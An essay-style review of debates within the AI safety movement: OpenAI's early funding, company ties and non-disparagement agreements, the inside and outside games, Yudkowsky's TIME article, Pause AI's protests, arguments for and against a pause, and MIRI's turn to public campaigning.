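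OpenAI launched with pledges of $1 billion, but Ngo cites a TechCrunch report that donors gave only $133 million. The $30 million grant would then be about 23% of all the donations OpenAI ever received, or 18% if the $133 million leaves out the grant, compared with 3% of the amount pledged. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so the grant could have paid for nearly a year of its work at that rate.

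We still can't infer much from the percentage about how much faster AI progressed. Investors, above all Microsoft, later gave OpenAI far more than its donors had, and their money paid for most of the training of its famous models. The grant mattered most if OpenAI would have struggled to attract those investors without it.

In the discussion of *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one person suggested that the grant to OpenAI might have sped up the race by 0.001% while making the company 5% more focused on alignment, which would be an excellent trade. Another thought the speed-up was far larger. A third guessed that even a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but wasn't confident. If AGI were 20 years away, 0.001% would be less than two hours and 0.1% about a week. Nobody in the exchange had measured either effect.

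The grant also involved a conflict of interest, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

### The case for the defence

One of Ngo's readers offered a simpler explanation for the history, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. Anyone who convinces the world that AGI matters will also inspire some people to build it. If so, the movement may have had no realistic strategy that would have gone much better, and it is not clear that the movement made a mistake.

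Other readers disagreed about what to compare the movement with. One said that a group has worked against its goal only if the goal would be better off had the group never existed. The movement probably passes that test, because without it there would be much less alignment research for models as capable as today's. Another preferred to compare the movement with other strategies it could have chosen, such as refusing to work on capabilities. That comparison is more useful to people choosing a career, and it makes the companies look worse. This commenter thought that if the movement had refused, most of Anthropic's staff might have worked on alignment, whereas about 90% now work on capabilities.

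Many people in the movement think it is good that Anthropic exists. A reader pointed out that it has produced some high-quality alignment research, probably more than the company that would have taken its place. It is also a leading developer that worries about an AI takeover and might support a pause. Ngo would feel much better about Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment. He fears that its leaders will always think the company is too altruistic to risk letting it fall behind, and so will never make a serious sacrifice for safety.

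Marks said things could have gone worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they can help with some research that is hard to grade automatically. He thinks building AI from language models probably had a lot to do with all three. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of that down to luck.

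When Marks asked for a fuller comparison of the benefits and harms, Ngo answered that it would depend on counterfactuals "that I don't think we can reliably evaluate", and he does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. His main accusation is that people who said they would favour alignment over capabilities did the reverse and made excuses for it, and that they should not be trusted with great power. This accusation no longer depends on a later AGI being better, but to support it he must show that their reasoning was dishonest or badly distorted at the time.

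His evidence for that is mixed. The overhang arguments do look like excuses. But a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of the companies, had praised an early OpenAI paper on learning from human feedback for measuring how the method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking the research had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

### Equity, contracts and fear

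Three of McLean's respondents made the separate complaint that the movement is too close to the companies. Many safety researchers work for these companies and some hold equity in them, which gives them a financial reason to keep quiet if they decide their employer is dangerous. Gleave wanted independent voices and suggested universities as one place to find them.

McLean added that contracts limit what some researchers can say about a former employer, in some cases for life. Days before he published, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper had described such an agreement at OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), likely worth millions of dollars.

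Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and promised to end the practice, according to IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024). He also said he had not known about it, although his signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. On 23 May, the day McLean's post appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from the terms. It told them it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. But the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

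A commenter on *OpenAI fallout* pointed out that "most" did not mean "all", and that anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so. The commenter had no evidence that OpenAI had left out its best-known critics.

Such an agreement can stay out of public view for years. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and publicly confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement only after he returned in September 2026 as a member of its nonprofit board, when readers of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) asked him. He said he held no OpenAI equity and had held none when he joined a US government agency after leaving. He also disputed the legal and practical analysis that one questioner had cited. A critic who had worried about his willingness to speak out found his explanation reasonable.

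Fear was part of the problem, as well as contracts. Ngo writes that fear of upsetting OpenAI's executives drove many of his actions there. When the board tried to fire Altman in 2023, several senior safety researchers pushed to bring him back because they were scared of losing their influence. Ngo also discovered that he had once voted down a post about criticising AGI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. This is one former employee's account, but he has little reason to make his own behaviour look worse than it was.

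DeepMind controlled speech differently. A former member of its communications and policy staff recalled that researchers asked about existential risk were told to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers who did not realise that AGI might be near, rather than from the company's leaders.

### Inside game and outside game

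Filan worried about the movement's ties to the companies, but he thought it needed to balance an inside game and an outside game. People playing the inside game join a company and try to make it more careful, while those playing the outside game pressure it from elsewhere, as environmentalists mostly do with oil companies. McLean found it hard to tell which works better. Elmore was more critical of the inside game, and condemned the hope of solving alignment through "elite shady back-room deals".

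Staying outside the AI companies can make it harder to keep a research group going. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, says that in early 2023 his group noticed several ways to get more out of language models. It did not publish them, and worked on the theory of agents instead. He says people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and his group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved.

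Christiano's appointment is a prominent new test of the inside game. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he joined the board committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he can attend the for-profit company's board meetings as an observer but cannot vote. In his statement, Christiano put the overall risk at 15% over the next three years and said that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He hopes to help change that from within.

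Ngo expects the appointment will mainly help OpenAI deflect criticism. He gave up his membership of Constellation, an office shared by several safety organisations, where Christiano's ideas are influential, in protest. A commenter on Christiano's statement thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to advise powerful institutions while others stay independent. This arrangement works only if enough people choose to stay independent, and McLean's respondents thought too few had.

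Insiders have had some visible effect. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* lists five of Anthropic's seven co-founders and the chief scientist of OpenAI among the signatories. Companies founded by people with no interest in safety would probably have produced fewer such signatories. But the signatories asked for tools to slow down, and signing did not commit any company to use them.

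Marks, an insider, thinks putting safety-minded people into companies for political leverage is currently a weak strategy. He expects employees to lose influence as AI systems do more of the research. He finds Anthropic's leaders generally responsive to good arguments, though he admits they might have tricked him into thinking so.

Outside pressure has won some formal safeguards. After a campaign by former employees, Nobel laureates and advocacy groups, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before letting OpenAI restructure, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). Directors of the new for-profit corporation must consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. The agreement with California also confirms that the safety committee can stop the release of a model, and requires OpenAI to give notice before materially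 changing the committee's authority. So Christiano's inside game now depends partly on a guarantee that outsiders obtained. However, one commenter warned that much of the danger comes before release, when the company trains models and uses them internally.

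## Messaging, the call for a pause, and the neglect of politics

Six respondents thought the movement communicated badly with the wider world, but they disagreed about what was wrong. Four found some of its voices too extreme or too weird. The examples in *Big Picture AI Safety* include Yudkowsky, who seemed too confident of disaster, and Pause AI, whose protests might start to put people off. Hubinger criticised Conjecture for opposing responsible scaling policies, which he thought sensible, on the grounds that they did not go far enough. Under such a policy, a company promises stronger safeguards once its models reach certain dangerous abilities. Hubinger's employer, Anthropic, had adopted one in September 2023, so he had an interest in defending them.

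Krueger thought the movement was too timid. In his view, people in AI safety are too scared to use phrases like "AI might take over", which get attention and explain the worry clearly.

He is probably right about attention, but attention may not bring support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising the public, argues that talking directly about existential risk will not build the civil society movement that AI policy needs. But the paper's list of films that mobilised people includes *The Day After* (1983), a film about nuclear war. So the problem may be more that an AI takeover is hard to picture than that the catastrophe is too large.

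*The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, 2026) reports that a 2025 Seismic poll ranked existential risk last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. The ranking doesn't show whether people have rejected the extinction argument or never heard it. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, thinks most laypeople and policymakers have never heard it. He designed a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to take it to institutions, and he complains that other policy groups care too much about respectability because they think their problem is persuasion.

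Trying to sound respectable also makes the message less accurate. One reader of McLean's post described people who warn officials about AI-made bioweapons even though they consider an AI takeover more likely. The reader thought this had led to poor policy. That seems plausible, since officials will write rules for the risks they hear about.

Cottier cared more about tone. He thought the low quality of argument, especially on Twitter, was making AI safety a polarised issue on which nothing would get done. He wanted people to show empathy for opponents and look for compromises, for example with those who want AI models to be freely available. He also thought the movement should have had clearer arguments ready before AI risk became mainstream.

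Elmore accepted that public campaigning could make AI safety a partisan issue, but thought the risk was worth taking. Her preferred framing was "the AGI companies versus everyone else". *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also recommends starting with the public's right to a say in decisions that affect everyone. This framing may avoid a fight between political parties, but it won't do much to bring about the compromise Cottier hoped for with the people on the other side.

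### What Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes

The movement's most notorious piece of messaging is Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He proposed shutting down all large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and making international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should be less scared of war than of a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

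He wrote in the article that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of one. He did not propose a nuclear strike, but Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, made this ranking sound closer to a recommendation.

Readers of McLean's post were still arguing about the passage a year later. One wrote that Yudkowsky should have known how people would react to talk of "nuking" datacentres without a lot of context. Another called this slander and said Yudkowsky had only described how to enforce a treaty, since force backs all law in the end. A third replied that most treaties depend on sanctions, diplomatic isolation and damage to a country's reputation, and regretted that the article had spread the opposite idea.

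The defence also omits that Yudkowsky's threat covered countries that had never signed the treaty, as a commenter pointed out in the EA Forum discussion of the TIME article. Bombing a country for breaking a rule it did not accept goes well beyond enforcing a treaty. One of McLean's readers was confident that Yudkowsky had expected a bad reaction and kept the line anyway, and thought this was a mistake even by Yudkowsky's own standards. If he wanted governments to consider a treaty, it probably was a mistake, because the line about airstrikes drew attention away from the treaty.

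### Pause AI's protests

Another reader said Pause AI's protests made them cringe, and compared the protests to vegans walking into McDonald's covered in blood. A member of Pause AI asked what the reader had seen, and wrote that the group had so far worn shirts, handed out leaflets, held signs, given speeches and chanted, though a few chants had "awkwardly petered out". The reader later admitted to being a bit harsh.

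The member thought any campaign has to trade publicity against respectability, and guessed that Pause AI had the balance about right. Another reader recommended smiling, avoiding loudspeakers and dropping chants like "Pause AI, we don't want to die", which make no sense to passers-by who don't know the argument. A third disliked the group's attempts to ally with opponents of AI art. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of how the protests affected people who saw them.

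### Would a pause backfire?

Three respondents thought that advocating a pause was a mistake, and one favoured a pause. But when McLean asked how the movement might prevent a catastrophe, three wanted to slow AI down in some way, and one explicitly opposed slowing it. So the balance of opinion depends a lot on the wording. Turner, for example, would prefer AI to develop more slowly, but he opposes the proposals for a pause because he thinks they are a panicked response to baseless theories of how AI would go wrong.

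Belrose makes the most developed case against a pause. In her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, she argues that researchers make AI safe by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would have confined them to GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She expected that alignment research during a pause would return to its pre-2020 state, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and speculated instead.

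Yudkowsky thinks researchers need time more than better models. He wrote in the TIME article that AI took more than 60 years to reach the abilities it had in 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also doubts that trial and error will work, because the first serious failure of a superhuman system might kill everyone. Belrose agrees that this would be a danger if AI improved very suddenly, but she expects gradual progress, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how suddenly AI will improve.

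That is why she worries about the overhang a pause would create. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and developers could start using all of it as soon as the pause ended.

Yudkowsky's plan partly avoids this problem. He proposed a ceiling on the computing power used to train any AI system, which governments would lower as training methods became more efficient. The ceiling would still hold if chips became cheaper, and governments could raise it slowly when they were ready. Belrose doubts that they would raise it slowly, and expects any pause to end hastily or haphazardly. Her argument is much weaker against a short pause. At the rate of improvement she uses, the same budget would buy only about 15% more computing power after six months, the length of the pause proposed in a well-known 2023 open letter.

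Finally, she argues that a pause would drive research underground or abroad. She expects illegal labs to rent computers in countries that have not paused, and the least cautious researchers to join companies there. *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the 2023 debate, adds that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause.

Pause advocates reply that they want international rules. Yudkowsky's plan, for example, would track every AI chip sold. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one advocate defended a pause as a stop-gap that would allow stronger international regulation. Belrose answered that nobody can assume a stop-gap will lead to a global agreement, and asked whether one that didn't would be worse than no pause. A reader of *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)* agreed that the key question was whether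 other countries would join.

But Belrose would oppose a global pause too, because she thinks enforcing it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. That objection leaves no version of a pause she would accept, so it needs a strong argument, but she mostly refers readers to other people's essays for one. Counting chips and inspecting datacentres would be intrusive but would fall far short of world government. Her point that a pause could lead to war is better supported, and she quotes Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes to make it.

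The idea of slowing AI development has become more respectable since the interviews. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees, which had about 1,337 signatures by Jack Clark's count, also asked only for the ability to slow down, which is much less than Pause AI demands. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that a pause could be extremely good but could easily be done very badly, and that almost nobody is thinking clearly about the difference.

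### Why the movement ignored politics

Three respondents said the movement had underestimated what it could achieve through the public and government. For years most people in AI safety considered policy a dead end. They hoped to solve the technical problems themselves and have whoever built the first AGI adopt their solutions.

Bernardi blamed the culture of the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. He thought they mistrusted governments, had too little faith in people's ability to solve coordination problems, and disliked consensus views in general. A reader of *Holly Elmore's Shortform* suggested another reason for their resistance. People could support regulation while it was hypothetical, because they imagined an ideal version. When it became a real prospect, they remembered how governments had handled COVID and lost their enthusiasm.

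Elmore suspected motivated reasoning. She thought many people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. In her account, MIRI set out to build AGI and never gave up that aim, but only began to prioritize making it safe. A commenter on *What just happened?* also recalled that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team, though Ngo suspected that the commenter was overstating this. If MIRI did hope to build the first AGI itself, it had less reason to ask governments for help.

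One reader of McLean's post thought the technical focus might have been right at the time. The reader argued that the early members were nerds with little talent for politics, so their campaigns would probably have failed and might have done harm. They cited a conference in Puerto Rico, which they said led to the founding of OpenAI. People with political skills joined later, and that may have been the right time to start political work. This is a reasonable defence of how the early members spent their own time, but it doesn't explain why they waited so long to recruit people who were better at politics.

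### The appearance of seeking power

Ngo told McLean that the movement was too "structurally power-seeking". It raised a lot of money, sought influence in companies and governments, tried to shape the values of AI systems, favoured people who shared its concerns when hiring and making grants, kept information secret and recruited high school students. Each of these can be justified to some degree, but outsiders can't easily tell people who gather power to prevent a catastrophe from people who just want power. Ngo thought this had made many of them deeply mistrustful.

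He proposed that the movement earn legitimacy by being open about what it is doing, explaining the risks in a way the public can follow, and prioritizing competence. He and Elmore thought people in the movement cared too much about their individual impact and too little about helping society solve the problem together.

Ngo's position has some tension. A commenter on *What just happened?* noted that he wants the movement to seek less power but also thinks it should have been more careful about alerting the public, companies and governments to AGI. A movement that keeps quiet can't earn much public trust. Ngo could reply that explaining a danger honestly is different from recruiting powerful people to a plan, but the same speech or book can easily do both.

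### MIRI's campaign

MIRI has gone furthest in the direction Elmore wanted by turning to public communication. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky and Soares had for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience. They met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office the next month.

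*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that MIRI puts too little effort into explaining itself to other alignment researchers, most of whom are less pessimistic than its leaders. The leaders want to stop AGI research entirely, and know that they will probably fail. This plan, which looks absurd on the surface, makes more sense if they put the probability of doom at around 99%, as the author thinks they do, because even a small chance of success would then be better than the alternative.

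Turnout so far has been small. The March protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that just over 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington named after the book. The same essay cites polls in which 77% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. Many Americans are therefore uneasy about AI, but few have yet acted on MIRI's message.

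### A broad coalition or narrow groups

*The AI safety movement needs normies* cites McLean's interviews to support its case for a broad coalition. It argues that the movement shut the public out, and that industry lobbyists and populists filled the gap. One network of pro-AI political groups has reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, says Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. He thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children and datacentres will draw far more people than protests about extinction, and that all of these concern the unaccountable power of AI companies.

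The interviews only modestly support this plan, because most complaints about insularity involved academics, ethicists and jargon rather than the general public.

Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argues that such a coalition would soon stop working on existential risk. A popular movement needs simple, fixed demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement founded on a pause at GPT-4's level of ability, for example, would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. Campaigners for safer roads can count deaths and change demands that aren't reducing them, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes, such as opposition to big technology companies, to take over the movement.

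Leicht also thinks that organising public support would make it less convincing. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He credits this partly to opposition that politicians believed was genuine, voiced in part by the populist Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If AI safety funders had paid to create that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. But McCoy can cite the same vote for his side, because people with no particular interest in extinction risk defeated a measure that the safety movement also opposed.

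Leicht also fears that the public will blame moderate experts for what radicals do. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public chat server. Pause AI condemned the attack "unequivocally", but news coverage still linked it to the group. An article in Transformer argues instead that political organising gives angry people something better to do. It points to the climate movement, which spent decades warning of catastrophe with less violence than one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

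The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leicht favours separate groups with narrow aims, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with support for laws against AI-generated child abuse material. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how little connects striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a datacentre and researchers who study superintelligence. Narrow groups could cooperate on particular bills without merging. This would meet most of Leicht's objections and give McCoy some of the constituencies he wants, though the bills that pass could still leave out existential risk.

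### Ngo's warning about Washington

By 2026 Ngo thought one of the movement's main political projects, trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously, was likely to repeat past failures. *What just happened?* lists it as one of four such strategies and leaves the detailed case to the last post of his series. He clearly has in mind the movement's earlier warnings about AGI to Silicon Valley's leaders, some of whom responded by founding OpenAI. A government that learns how powerful AGI could be might also decide to build it first.

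Ngo thinks most attempts to influence AI policy can easily backfire, because politics is so adversarial. The one political goal he considers reliable enough to plan around is justified trust between the main players, such as rival AI companies or the United States and China.

One reader objected that the government is among the few bodies able to restrain a company that ignores voluntary commitments, such as xAI. Another commenter thought that telling officials about existential risk would probably slow AI down, but could speed it up if they concluded that America should build AGI first and promise to be careful. Ngo's warning would have been more useful a few years earlier. Governments already want to win at AI for economic and military reasons, so if the safety movement stayed silent, they would still race but hear less about the danger.
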